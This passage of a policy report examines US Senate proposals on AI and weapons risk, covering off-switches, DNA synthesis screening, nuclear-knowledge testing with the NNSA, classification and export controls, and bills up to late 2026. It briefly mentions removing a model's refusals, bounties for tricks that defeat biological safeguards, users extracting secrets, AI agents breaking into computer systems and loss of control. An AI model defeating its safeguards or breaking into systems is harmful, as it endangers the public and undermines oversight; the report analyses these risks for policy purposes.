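Several of the stronger measures suit runaway AI better than misuse. Bengio proposed an off-switch that a regulator could trigger and nobody could reverse. If a model had already told someone how to make a weapon, that person would still have the instructions after the model was switched off. Russell wanted every copy of an open model to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down. Someone who can remove a model's refusals could presumably remove that code too. Russell also mentioned a proposal to build the controls into hardware, which would make them harder to remove but would require chipmakers to cooperate and perhaps many chips already in use to be replaced.

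Bourgon's international plan also depended on controlling chips. He wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build AI smarter than humans until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Members would register advanced chips, keep them from countries outside the coalition and eventually confine the most advanced work to a few monitored data centres. This could slow the training of the largest models, which requires many chips. It would do less to reduce weapons risk, because running or adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips, as does training many biological design tools.

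Any of these rules could fail if someone stole a model. Bourgon noted that AI executives admitted they could not protect their models from a determined state. Bengio proposed several government-funded laboratories in different democracies, which would provide more places to work on defences against misuse but also more targets for theft.

### Controls on knowledge and materials

Ng thought that if AI ever made a biological attack dramatically easier, it would probably be by revealing specialized procedures that the public did not know or that search engines had been adjusted to hide. In that case, he wrote in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, developers should keep classified or otherwise hard-to-get knowledge out of their training data. This protection would remain after the weights were released, like Meta's choice of training data for Llama 2 and unlike Anthropic's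 filters.

Removing classified procedures from training data would help only if the danger came from classified information. Casagrande's tests suggested that models could also help an attacker by explaining published science and working out why a procedure had failed. Developers could leave out published research on dangerous viruses as well, but the model would then be less useful to people who develop vaccines. Developers would also struggle to find classified procedures in their data without a list of what to look for, and governments would be reluctant to write one.

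An attacker who obtained a document excluded from the training data could still give it to the model, and a very capable model might work out the procedure from general biology. But the attacker would have to know what was missing and where to find it, and a novice is least likely to know. Excluding the data would therefore protect best against novices, who worried the senators' guests most, and least against a state with its own experts.

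Ng also wanted to require companies that manufacture biological organisms to check their products and customers more carefully. Titus supported stronger screening by DNA suppliers because an AI-designed sequence can't hurt anyone until someone physically makes it. Screening works the same way whichever model the attacker used and whether or not that model had safeguards. Two of the participants most worried about overregulating AI were willing to put more duties on biology companies, a far smaller industry.

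Suppliers who check orders against known dangerous sequences may miss one that AI has altered, and Titus wanted researchers to measure this weakness. Also checking the customer helps, because a supplier can turn away a suspicious buyer without recognizing what they ordered. If screening is voluntary, an attacker could still look for a supplier that does not check.

DNA screening also does nothing to prevent most chemical weapons. Someone making one of the toxic compounds in Russell's example would order ordinary chemicals, so a DNA supplier would never see the order.

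## What the Senate roadmap would have funded against AI-enabled weapons

In their May 2024 roadmap, the four senators addressed CBRN weapons mainly by calling on Congress to fund work on them. They wanted money to test AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, to assess and reduce CBRN threats that AI makes worse, and to advance AI-assisted chemistry and biology along with safeguards. They did not say how much any of this should cost. In a separate paragraph, they warned that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons and referred their colleagues to two commissions for advice, although one had not yet settled its recommendations.

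### The $32 billion and the defence list

The roadmap's best-known figure, $32 billion a year, was a target for federal spending on "(non-defense) AI innovation" only. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group took the target from a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and wanted spending to reach at least that level as soon as possible. The target covered areas such as civilian research, chip design, shared computing for scientists and grants for election security.

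The weapons items come first on a separate list of twelve defence priorities, which also includes military logistics, software for autonomous weapons platforms and tools for applying procurement rules. The senators supported funding this list at a level "commensurate with the requirements" of national security, which could mean a few million dollars or several billion.

The two lists are divided more by budget category than by purpose. Some of the civilian money would also have helped address weapons risk, because the senators wanted to fund AI testing at NIST and the new AI Safety Institute. Nobody can work out how much the roadmap would have spent on weapons risk, because part of that spending has no figure and the rest is a small, unstated share of a very large total.

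The senators also tied the defence list to "any emergency appropriations for AI", which would come on top of the yearly appropriations acts that normally fund agencies. The annual defence authorization act can create a programme and suggest a budget, but it does not usually provide the money. *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, 2024) reported that the senators hoped several "base hits", meaning narrow bills on single subjects, would become law that year. Congress passed no emergency AI bill before its term ended on 3 January 2025, but federal agencies did some of the work under presidential orders, using their existing budgets.

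### Testing what models know about nuclear weapons

The first item would have funded "testbeds and model evaluation tools" at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. A testbed here is a closed computer system on which staff with security clearances can question a model safely. The evaluation tools would be sets of questions and ways of scoring the answers.

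The NNSA can check whether a model has described a warhead correctly. A commercial developer cannot, because the right answer is secret. Harris had a milder version of this problem in September 2023, when he needed a biologist to check Llama 2's anthrax instructions. Many biologists could have done that, but very few people can evaluate a nuclear weapon design, and most of them work for governments. They also need a secure place to do it, because they would have to treat a correct answer as secret.

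Biden's executive order had already told the Department of Energy to develop such tests. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed that instruction nine days later in his testimony to a Senate health subcommittee, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023). The senators were in effect offering to fund the work. That could have mattered when Trump later revoked the order, because a programme with its own money from Congress would have been harder to end.

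Testing of AI models for nuclear risks went ahead without the emergency money. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024, a month before the roadmap came out, to find out whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum telling the Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The cooperation with Anthropic continued under Trump, and in August 2025 the company announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as student questions about reactors. In preliminary tests it classified 96 per cent of conversations correctly.

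The classifier offers a way around the secrecy problem, because government experts can tell a company which signs to look for without explaining the physics behind them. But Anthropic took part by choice, and another developer could refuse. The classifier also detects only worrying questions and doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone build a bomb.

### Assessing and reducing the threats

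The second item would have funded the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, along with other agencies, for "assessment and mitigation" of AI-enhanced CBRN threats. Assessment means finding out how large a threat is, through experiments, expert studies and intelligence. Mitigation could mean almost anything that reduces it, including software filters, air sensors, vaccines and protective suits. The senators did not say which of these measures to fund or which department should do what.

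The case for spending on assessment was strong because RAND's planning exercise, published four months before the roadmap, was too small to detect a modest effect. Most research groups can't afford larger trials, and a developer that pays for its own trial has an interest in the result.

The NSCEB, the biotechnology commission that Congress had created, made more specific proposals. Its January staff paper on AI and biology, *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), suggested that NIST oversee an independent group to assess the risks of different models quickly enough not to hold up research. It also proposed yearly intelligence assessments of emerging threats and possible defences, published openly with a secret annex if necessary. A March staff paper, *Policy Options to Promote Biotechnology in the Defense and Intelligence Communities* (2024), suggested that the Director of National Intelligence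 tell Congress what it would cost to monitor biotechnology threats properly and what other intelligence work would suffer as a result.

Events in 2025 showed that a single study would not have been enough. The National Academies study that Biden's order had called for came out that year. According to the National Academies' *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, no available AI tool for biology could design a novel virus. That conclusion already needed qualifying by December, when Jassi Pannu, a doctor and researcher at Inglesby's centre, testified to a House subcommittee. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, reported that researchers had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages and had made working viruses from them. Bacteriophages infect bacteria, not people, and a human pathogen would be a much harder project.

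The government now does some regular testing through the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI works with leading developers to test how much language models could help someone develop biological weapons. Pannu was encouraged by this but pointed out that biological design tools and automated laboratories had received less attention, and that developers often released new biological models without basic safety checks. She wanted Congress to let CAISI define the few biological models dangerous enough to need oversight, and to have it review the definition at least every six months.

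As of December 2025, no federal law required companies to report their safety tests to CAISI. CAISI's budget was also insecure. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, urged Congress to fund CAISI and NIST despite proposed cuts.

### Paying for the hazard and the protection together

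The third item would have funded "AI-augmented chemical and biological synthesis" and safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens. To make a compound, a chemist has to find a series of reactions that produces it from available ingredients. AI can suggest the series, predict which steps will work and direct the robots that carry them out. In biology, AI can help design a stretch of DNA and plan how to build an organism that contains it.

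This item would have funded both the technology that creates the risk and protection against it. There are good reasons to fund both, since the same methods could produce medicines and defences against an attack. NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) mentions sensors that could recognize a chemical or biological agent in real time, and an engineered human enzyme that could deactivate nerve agents such as sarin in the blood. But the senators did not say how to divide the money, or require progress on safeguards as a condition for advancing work on synthesis.

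The technology has since moved faster than the safeguards. Pannu told the subcommittee that in December 2025 Ginkgo Bioworks announced a $47 million government contract to build a fully autonomous microbe laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A month earlier, Trump had launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to combine federal scientific data for use with AI. Language models were also getting better at running laboratory equipment. Pannu cited ABC-Bench, a test in which the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments, and wrote code that worked in a real laboratory.

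This is relevant to the dispute over practical skill because very few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could complete its core tasks by hand, with or without AI. If they could have sent instructions to a robotic laboratory, their lack of manual skill would have mattered much less. The laboratory's owners would then have to check what customers were trying to make, a job DNA suppliers already have.

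### Synthesis screening since 2023

DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check orders and customers, is the most developed safeguard of the kind the senators wanted to fund, though they never mentioned DNA suppliers by name. More than 30 leading suppliers, most of them American, have promised to screen voluntarily, but the checks cost money, and suppliers that skip them can charge less.

In November 2023, Inglesby had asked Congress to give the Department of Health and Human Services the power to require every buyer of synthetic DNA or RNA, regardless of who funded the research, to use a supplier that screens both orders and customers. A month later, the NSCEB reported that nobody had codified best practices for screening or for building safeguards into the machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. The roadmap does not propose a legal requirement for screening.

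Biden's science office published its screening framework on 29 April 2024, sixteen days before the roadmap. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and Inglesby's centre kept a public list of those that did. The NSCEB complained in its April 2025 final report that the government had taken 13 years to update its screening guidance, and that the guidance still covered only federal research. Screening was still voluntary for suppliers in February 2025, according to the report's chapter *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*.

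Trump's written policy went further than Biden's. In a May 2025 executive order, he told the science office to replace the framework within 90 days and include a way to enforce it. He also asked for a legislative proposal to extend screening to buyers without federal money, as Inglesby had wanted. In its AI Action Plan that July, the administration again called for enforcement instead of self-certification, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

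When Pannu testified on 17 December 2025, the replacement was more than four months late. She said the delay had left companies without regulatory clarity, and she urged Congress to write a universal screening law and put either Commerce or Health and Human Services in charge. Presidents from both parties had by then supported screening, but the new enforcement system did not exist. Buyers without federal funding had no legal duty to use a supplier that screened orders.

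The NSCEB had proposed a new federal body that would take over enforcement immediately, license high-security laboratories, run a whistleblower scheme and fund research on better safeguards. One agency with clear responsibility would improve on the existing arrangement, in which the health department, the FBI and the White House each handle part of the policy. The commission preferred to put the new body in the Department of Commerce, partly because Commerce has a culture of promoting innovation. That could make its rules easier for industry to accept, but a department whose job is to help an industry grow may also be slow to restrain it.

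A legal requirement would not make the checks work better. Titus had asked in December 2023 whether sequences designed with AI could evade them, and two years later Pannu listed designing such sequences among the things biological models could already do. The NSCEB wanted researchers to develop machine-learning tools to assess how concerning an unfamiliar sequence is. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) likewise calls for screening that adapts to new threats because lists of known ones are increasingly inadequate.

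A buyer can also split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from several suppliers, so that none sees enough to be suspicious. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has proposed screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and building a central system to spot pieces that belong together across suppliers. That system would hold many companies' confidential designs, so it would need protection from spies and thieves.

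### What the two commissions had recommended by May 2024

The senators wrote that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". They pointed committees to the advice of the NSCEB and the NSCAI, including their advice on stopping adversaries from obtaining what they would need for an AI-enhanced bioweapons programme.

Young served on the NSCEB with Titus and was chairing it by the time of its final report. Its other members included Alex Padilla, who had attended the December risk session, and Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. These ties gave the four senators access to expertise, but the committees' advice came from a fairly small circle.

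The wording also implied more advice than the NSCEB was giving. Both of its 2024 lists of options came with a note that they were "ideas that the Commission is considering". Seven of the eleven options in the January list were meant to promote American innovation, such as a network of laboratories that scientists could use remotely. The other four dealt with oversight or future risks, and one of these was for AI developers and scientific journals to agree on when to publish the code of a potentially harmful model.

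The NSCEB welcomed the roadmap in a press release five days after it came out and promised legislative recommendations later in the year. It quoted the senators' advice to consider its work but left out the part about adversaries and bioweapons.

The NSCEB's staff had been less worried about chatbots than many of the forum guests. In NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), published in January, they concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because the models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet. They cited the RAND exercise for this, and Titus's forum statement on the need for better ways to measure risk. Their main concern was an expert with a biological design tool:

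| User | Main risk with a language model | Main risk with a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | May wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | None of concern, since an amateur probably could not use the tool |
| Expert | None of concern | Could design a more harmful pathogen, or one that evades screening or detection |

The NSCEB staff's summary was reasonable given the thin evidence, and the staff acknowledged that few studies had measured the risk, but it now looks outdated. Pannu reported in 2025 that some language models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, and that AI agents were making biological models easier for non-experts to use. The NSCEB's staff had anticipated the second development, noting that one drug company already had a chatbot that operated its design tools, though only its own employees could use it. The Atlantic Council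 wrote in July 2026 that language models could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

The NSCAI gave its advice even earlier, in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* warned that the government was "not prepared to defend the United States" in the age of AI. The commission wanted national security agencies to give biology more attention and the government to broaden its biodefence strategy. It finished its work more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so committees could not expect to learn much about chatbots from its report.

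### Keeping the means from adversaries

The senators did not say which capabilities an adversary might need to buy. A government that wanted to use AI to develop a biological weapon would need computing power, design tools, pathogen data, DNA, laboratory equipment and trained staff. It could probably make its own DNA, so screening by American suppliers would hinder it much less than it would a terrorist.

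Neither of the NSCEB's 2024 lists contains a proposal for keeping such things from an adversary. The closest item, on the March list, was whether American export controls were making it harder to share information with allies, which is almost the opposite concern. A year later, the commission's final report recommended keeping China from obtaining sensitive American biological data, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary for members of Congress, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025).

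Controlling access to data may be one of the better ways to intervene. Pannu was most concerned about a small class of experimental results that show how changes to a dangerous virus's genes affect its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads or whether it escapes immunity. A developer could use such results to train a model that designs worse viruses, and once they are public, anyone can copy them anonymously. Pannu and her colleagues proposed five levels of control, with no restrictions on most biological data and the strictest on the most dangerous. Approved scientists would work with the restricted data inside secure computer systems.

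The National Academies found in 2025 that no known dataset could train a tool to design a novel virus, so governments could still set the rules before the most dangerous collections exist. That December, Congress was considering a bill, based on the NSCEB's advice, for a "Web of Biological Data" with different levels of access. The drawback of restricting access is that researchers developing vaccines need some of the same results, and other countries might publish theirs regardless.

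Congress did pass one law on biotechnology and foreign rivals, a revised version of the BIOSECURE Act, as part of the defence authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025. NSCEB had reported in September 2024 that several of its commissioners applauded the House for passing an earlier version. The law restricts federal agencies from doing business with certain foreign biotechnology companies, or with contractors that use those companies' products for federal work. It may keep those companies from getting some American genetic data, but it regulates what the American government buys and doesn't stop a foreign weapons programme from buying biotechnology elsewhere.

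## What the Senate roadmap proposed on testing, classifying and exporting powerful models

The four senators also discussed general controls on the most powerful AI models, which would cover weapons and other dangers. They wanted committees to consider testing models before release, restricting their export and classifying the most dangerous ones as secret. They proposed no new legal duty for developers in these passages. Other senators had gone further a month earlier, and several have tried since, but none of their proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026.

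### Rules based on what a model can do

Some experts at the forums suggested deciding which AI systems need rules by a model's size, measured in computing power or parameters, and others by its use. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to consider deciding by capability, in a "resilient risk regime" that would also protect companies' proprietary information and leave room for innovation. Regular updates would keep the rules in line with the latest research on what models can do.

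For weapons risk, classifying models by their capabilities is the right choice in principle. A hospital or bank can tell a regulator what it uses AI for, but someone planning to make a nerve agent won't. Size is also a poor guide to a model's risk, particularly for biological design tools.

A law based on a model's capability requires a way to measure that capability, and in May 2024 nobody could do that reliably. The senators acknowledged this and suggested that committees look for "proxy metrics" to use where tests were not good enough. The obvious proxy is computing power, so the first version of such a law might look much like one based on model size.

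To improve the tests, the senators wanted committees to support common red-teaming methods, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults) and standards for commercial auditors. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered such bounties for tricks that defeat their biological safeguards. The senators also suggested using federal purchasing, presumably by having agencies favour products that had passed good tests. That would put pressure on companies that sell to the government, but not on developers who give their models away.

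### Testing before release

In their chapter on AI risks, the senators addressed companies directly only once, encouraging them to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". The industry had no common standard for weapons risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had each written their own thresholds, and many developers had none. Six days after the roadmap came out, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but each company would still set its own limits.

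The senators wanted committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" to evaluate a model before deployment, but suggested none themselves. A law could cover models that are above a certain size, whose predecessors did worryingly well in testing, or that were trained on data about dangerous viruses. For weapons risk, the best reason to require a test may be that the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

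The senators also did not say what should happen if a model did badly on a test. If a company only has to test a model and report the result, it can release a dangerous model as long as it reports the result honestly. To prevent that, Congress would have to give someone the power to block a release, and the senators did not discuss who that might be.

The roadmap took no side on open-weight models. It asked committees to "investigate the policy implications" of different ways to release a model, including options between fully closed and fully open. For example, a developer might let customers adapt a model on the company's own servers, or give the weights only to vetted researchers. In July 2024, in a report Biden had ordered, the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for signs of danger.

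The senators also wondered whether AI needed its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and electricity companies already have such centres, where competitors warn one another about threats and often warn the government too. An AI company that had banned a customer for asking how to grow a pathogen could warn its rivals before the customer tried them. The centre would need privacy rules, since most people who ask alarming questions are students, novelists or scientists. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, but mainly to share information about computer security threats.

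### Secrets a model might leak or work out

The senators encouraged the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work with AI developers so that models would not inadvertently leak or reconstruct "sensitive or classified information".

Keeping classified material out of the training data, as Ng had proposed, makes a model less likely to leak secrets, but it doesn't stop the model from reconstructing them by combining facts that are each public. Governments have long worried that a patient analyst could do the same with open publications, and a language model is trained on far more of them than any analyst has read.

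To stop a model from reconstructing a secret, its developer must know which questions lead towards it, and the government is reluctant to reveal them. The classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA partly solves this problem for nuclear weapons. The senators' recommendation covered only inadvertent disclosure, but a tool like this also helps when a user deliberately tries to extract a secret.

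### Restricted Data and model weights

In a single bullet point of the roadmap, the senators proposed that committees develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would pose "such a grave risk to national security" in an adversary's hands that it should be considered classified. They suggested drawing on how the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data.

Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Someone who passes on such data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life.

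Most government secrets are classified only when an official decides to classify them, which the official can do only if the government owns the information, produced it, paid for it or otherwise controls it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the law covers it as soon as it exists, without any such decision, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. In 2001 the Department of Energy used this power to classify parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

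This probably explains why the senators chose the example. The government does not own a model that a company trains with its own money, and normally cannot classify it. Restricted Data is the main precedent for making private work secret.

The comparison holds in some other ways. Like a weapon design, a model's weights are information that a thief can copy quickly and nobody can take back. The Department of Energy also has decades of experience with guarded buildings, isolated computers and security clearances, which would protect a model much better than the measures most companies use.

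The comparison with Restricted Data fails when someone has to decide what counts as secret. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, and a trained person who reads a document can usually tell whether it describes a warhead. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a developer has to test the model to learn what it can do, often after hundreds of employees without clearances have worked on it. If the model were classified from the moment it was created, those employees would have been handling classified information without knowing it. Congress would have to choose a later point for classification to begin, such as a result on a government test.

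Secrecy would also block far more legitimate uses of a model than of a warhead design. Few people need to know how a warhead works, but a model that can help with a pathogen may also write software, help doctors and answer millions of ordinary questions. The government could classify the weights and still let the company sell filtered access to the model, but it would then have to decide whether the model's answers were secret too. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get the clearance that Restricted Data requires.

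The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium has reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a leaked design is not enough to build a bomb. A stolen AI model, however, can run on computers that anyone can rent, and foreign rivals may publish equally capable models.

The courts have never settled how far the government can suppress private work on weapons. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which the journalist Howard Morland had based on unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. A developer prevented from publishing a model's weights could object on free-speech grounds, as the magazine did, though a judge would first have to decide whether weights are speech.

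If a model produced a correct nuclear warhead design, the text would arguably be Restricted Data under existing law, and so classified from the moment it was written. Congress has never created such a category for biology or chemistry, so the senators' idea could have made the most difference for biological and chemical weapons, where the line between dangerous and useful knowledge is hardest to draw.

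### Export controls on models

The senators wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already requires licences to send advanced chips to certain countries. The senators also asked committees to look into security mechanisms built into the chips. These could, for example, help officials find out where a chip ended up.

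An export licence requirement would stop an American company from selling a model's weights to a foreign laboratory without permission. But American export rules generally do not cover technology that is already published, so a company could need a licence to send its weights to one customer abroad, yet not need one to post them publicly for anyone to download. Controlling the weights also would not stop someone abroad from asking the model questions over the internet.

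In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, so it would not have affected a terrorist using one. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### What the senators asked for

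The senators' wording shows how far they were from drafting a law:

| Subject | What the senators encouraged | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on capability | "consider" them | Committees |
| Testing before release | "develop an analytical framework" for when to require it | Committees |
| Open and closed release | "investigate the policy implications" | Committees |
| Information-sharing centre | "explore whether there is a need" | Committees |
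| Leaks of classified information | "work with commercial AI developers" | Two departments and the intelligence director's office |
| Export controls on models | "develop a framework" for "when, or if" | Committees |
| Classified models | "develop a framework" for when | Committees |
| Research on AI risks | "develop legislation" | Committees |

The senators call for legislation only in the last row, and that legislation would promote research. They set no deadlines for any of the work on powerful models. They could be firmer when they agreed. Elsewhere in the roadmap, they support "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and list what it should contain.

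### The narrower plan from Romney, Reed, Moran and King

In April 2024, a bipartisan group of four other senators had agreed on a more definite proposal. The group consisted of Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. Their *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks* dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and did not address jobs, elections or copyright.

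Under their plan, a developer would notify a federal oversight body when it started building a very large model, protect it against theft and add safeguards against the four threats. Before release, the developer would have the model evaluated and apply for a licence. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a more dangerous one might go only to vetted customers. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to check who their customers were. The senators had not decided whether the oversight body should be a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several agencies.

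At the forums, Titus had warned that rules on AI in biology would hold back medicine, but this plan was so narrow that it would have left nearly all of that work alone. Ng would still have objected to the licence and to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which matched Biden's general limit.

That threshold was also the plan's main weakness, because it applied even to models built for bioengineering, for which Biden had set a limit a thousand times lower. ESM3, a large protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. That exceeded Biden's limit for biological models but was only about a hundredth of the senators' threshold. The plan would have required licenses for large chatbots but missed most of the tools that worried the NSCEB.

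The roadmap does not mention the Romney plan. In December 2024 the plan's four sponsors, joined by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They settled who would be in charge by proposing an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would examine the largest models for the same threats. The title suggests that they were already writing for a Congress and a president more interested in beating China than in safety. The bill had no real chance of passing because they introduced it only weeks before the congressional term ended and Romney retired.

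### How people received the roadmap

The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, welcomed the senators' attention to the risks of very powerful AI but wanted faster action and thought the United States was well behind Europe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole roadmap and found that the senators constantly promised both the benefits of AI and protection from it. They could easily promise both because they never had to choose between them, as they would have with a rule that delayed a useful model for three months of biological testing.

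A coalition of civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, published a "shadow report" called *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They complained that the senators had given money to industry and very little protection to the public. The groups were mostly concerned with workers, privacy and discrimination, so they wanted different laws from the people worried about weapons, though both wanted binding ones.

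Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) repeated this complaint two years after the roadmap, writing in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the senators had emphasized new funding and said little about guardrails. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings instead of private meetings. They argued that the private meetings contributed to the failure of later bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

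It is hard to tell how much the secrecy mattered. Bengio, Russell and Amodei had warned a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks at an open hearing in July 2023, and their warning led to no law either. But public hearings might have exposed weak evidence earlier. If Harris had described his anthrax test under oath, a senator could have asked to see the results.

The four senators had a reasonable case for handing the work to committees. They wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and weapons risk is an example. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, the Banking Committee handles export controls, the Armed Services Committee handles nuclear weapons, and the health committee handles much of the law on dangerous pathogens. These committees have specialist staff and can send bills to the full Senate, which an informal group of four cannot do.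 The evidence about AI and weapons in May 2024 was also so limited that a detailed law might have set a wrong threshold that stayed in place for years.

Dividing the work among so many committees also meant that no one was responsible if nothing happened. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee did approve a bill that the roadmap cites, the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the full Senate never voted on it.

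### Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information on request, including the model's weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

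The Department of Energy is a sensible choice to test models for weapons risks, since it includes the NNSA. Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted it to measure other dangers, such as the chance that people would lose control of a system. But the department could not block the release of a model that did badly in testing, so a developer that cooperated fully could still publish a dangerous model right afterward. The department would use the results to draw up a plan for permanent oversight, which Congress could adopt or ignore.

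The bill still had not received a vote a year later. In September 2026 its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By then their main example was not weapons but AI agents that had broken into websites and other computer systems.

### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft

That autumn, a draft bill by three senators with more power over the Senate's agenda was more likely to become law. John Thune of South Dakota was the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz of Texas chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota was the leading Democrat in the talks. Cruz said the bill was meant to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). AI companies and advocacy groups had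 seen the draft and were sending comments, but the senators had not published it, so its terms are known only from people involved in the talks.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, gave the fullest account of the proposal. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

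| | Romney plan, 2024 | Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber | These and others, including loss of control | "Catastrophic risks", including biological and nuclear weapons |
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
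| Who oversees testing | Undecided | Department of Energy | In dispute |
| When the government could stop a release | If it refused a licence | If the developer did not comply | If it judged the model unsafe |

The draft comes closest to the roadmap's idea of rules based on capability. It would apparently let a developer release a model unless the government stepped in, whereas a licence requires the developer to persuade the government first. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That power could matter more than the duty to take those steps, because a lawsuit after a biological attack would come too late.

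Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted something stronger. Rozen quotes her as saying that scientists at the national laboratories should test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Klobuchar also wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the argument was partly about which experts to use. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already works with the companies, while the laboratories know far more about weapons. A law could use both, but someone would have to settle their disagreements.

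The senators also planned to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the risks. One aide gave Rozen the example of someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. There is a good argument for a single national rule here, since states have no access to classified weapons knowledge and a model released in one state is available in all of them. But if the federal rule turned out to be weak, states could not enforce stronger ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others signed a letter to Senate leaders asking Congress to set a minimum standard, leave states free to go further, and require independent audits (ARI, 2026).

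California had already gone further on audits. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, describes two new state laws, one on independent organizations to assess the risks of frontier models and another on a register of AI auditors. The state has until January 2028 to designate the organizations and until January 2029 to set up the register. The White House had given a few companies the outline of a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered weapons.

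### Where the Senate bills stood in December 2026

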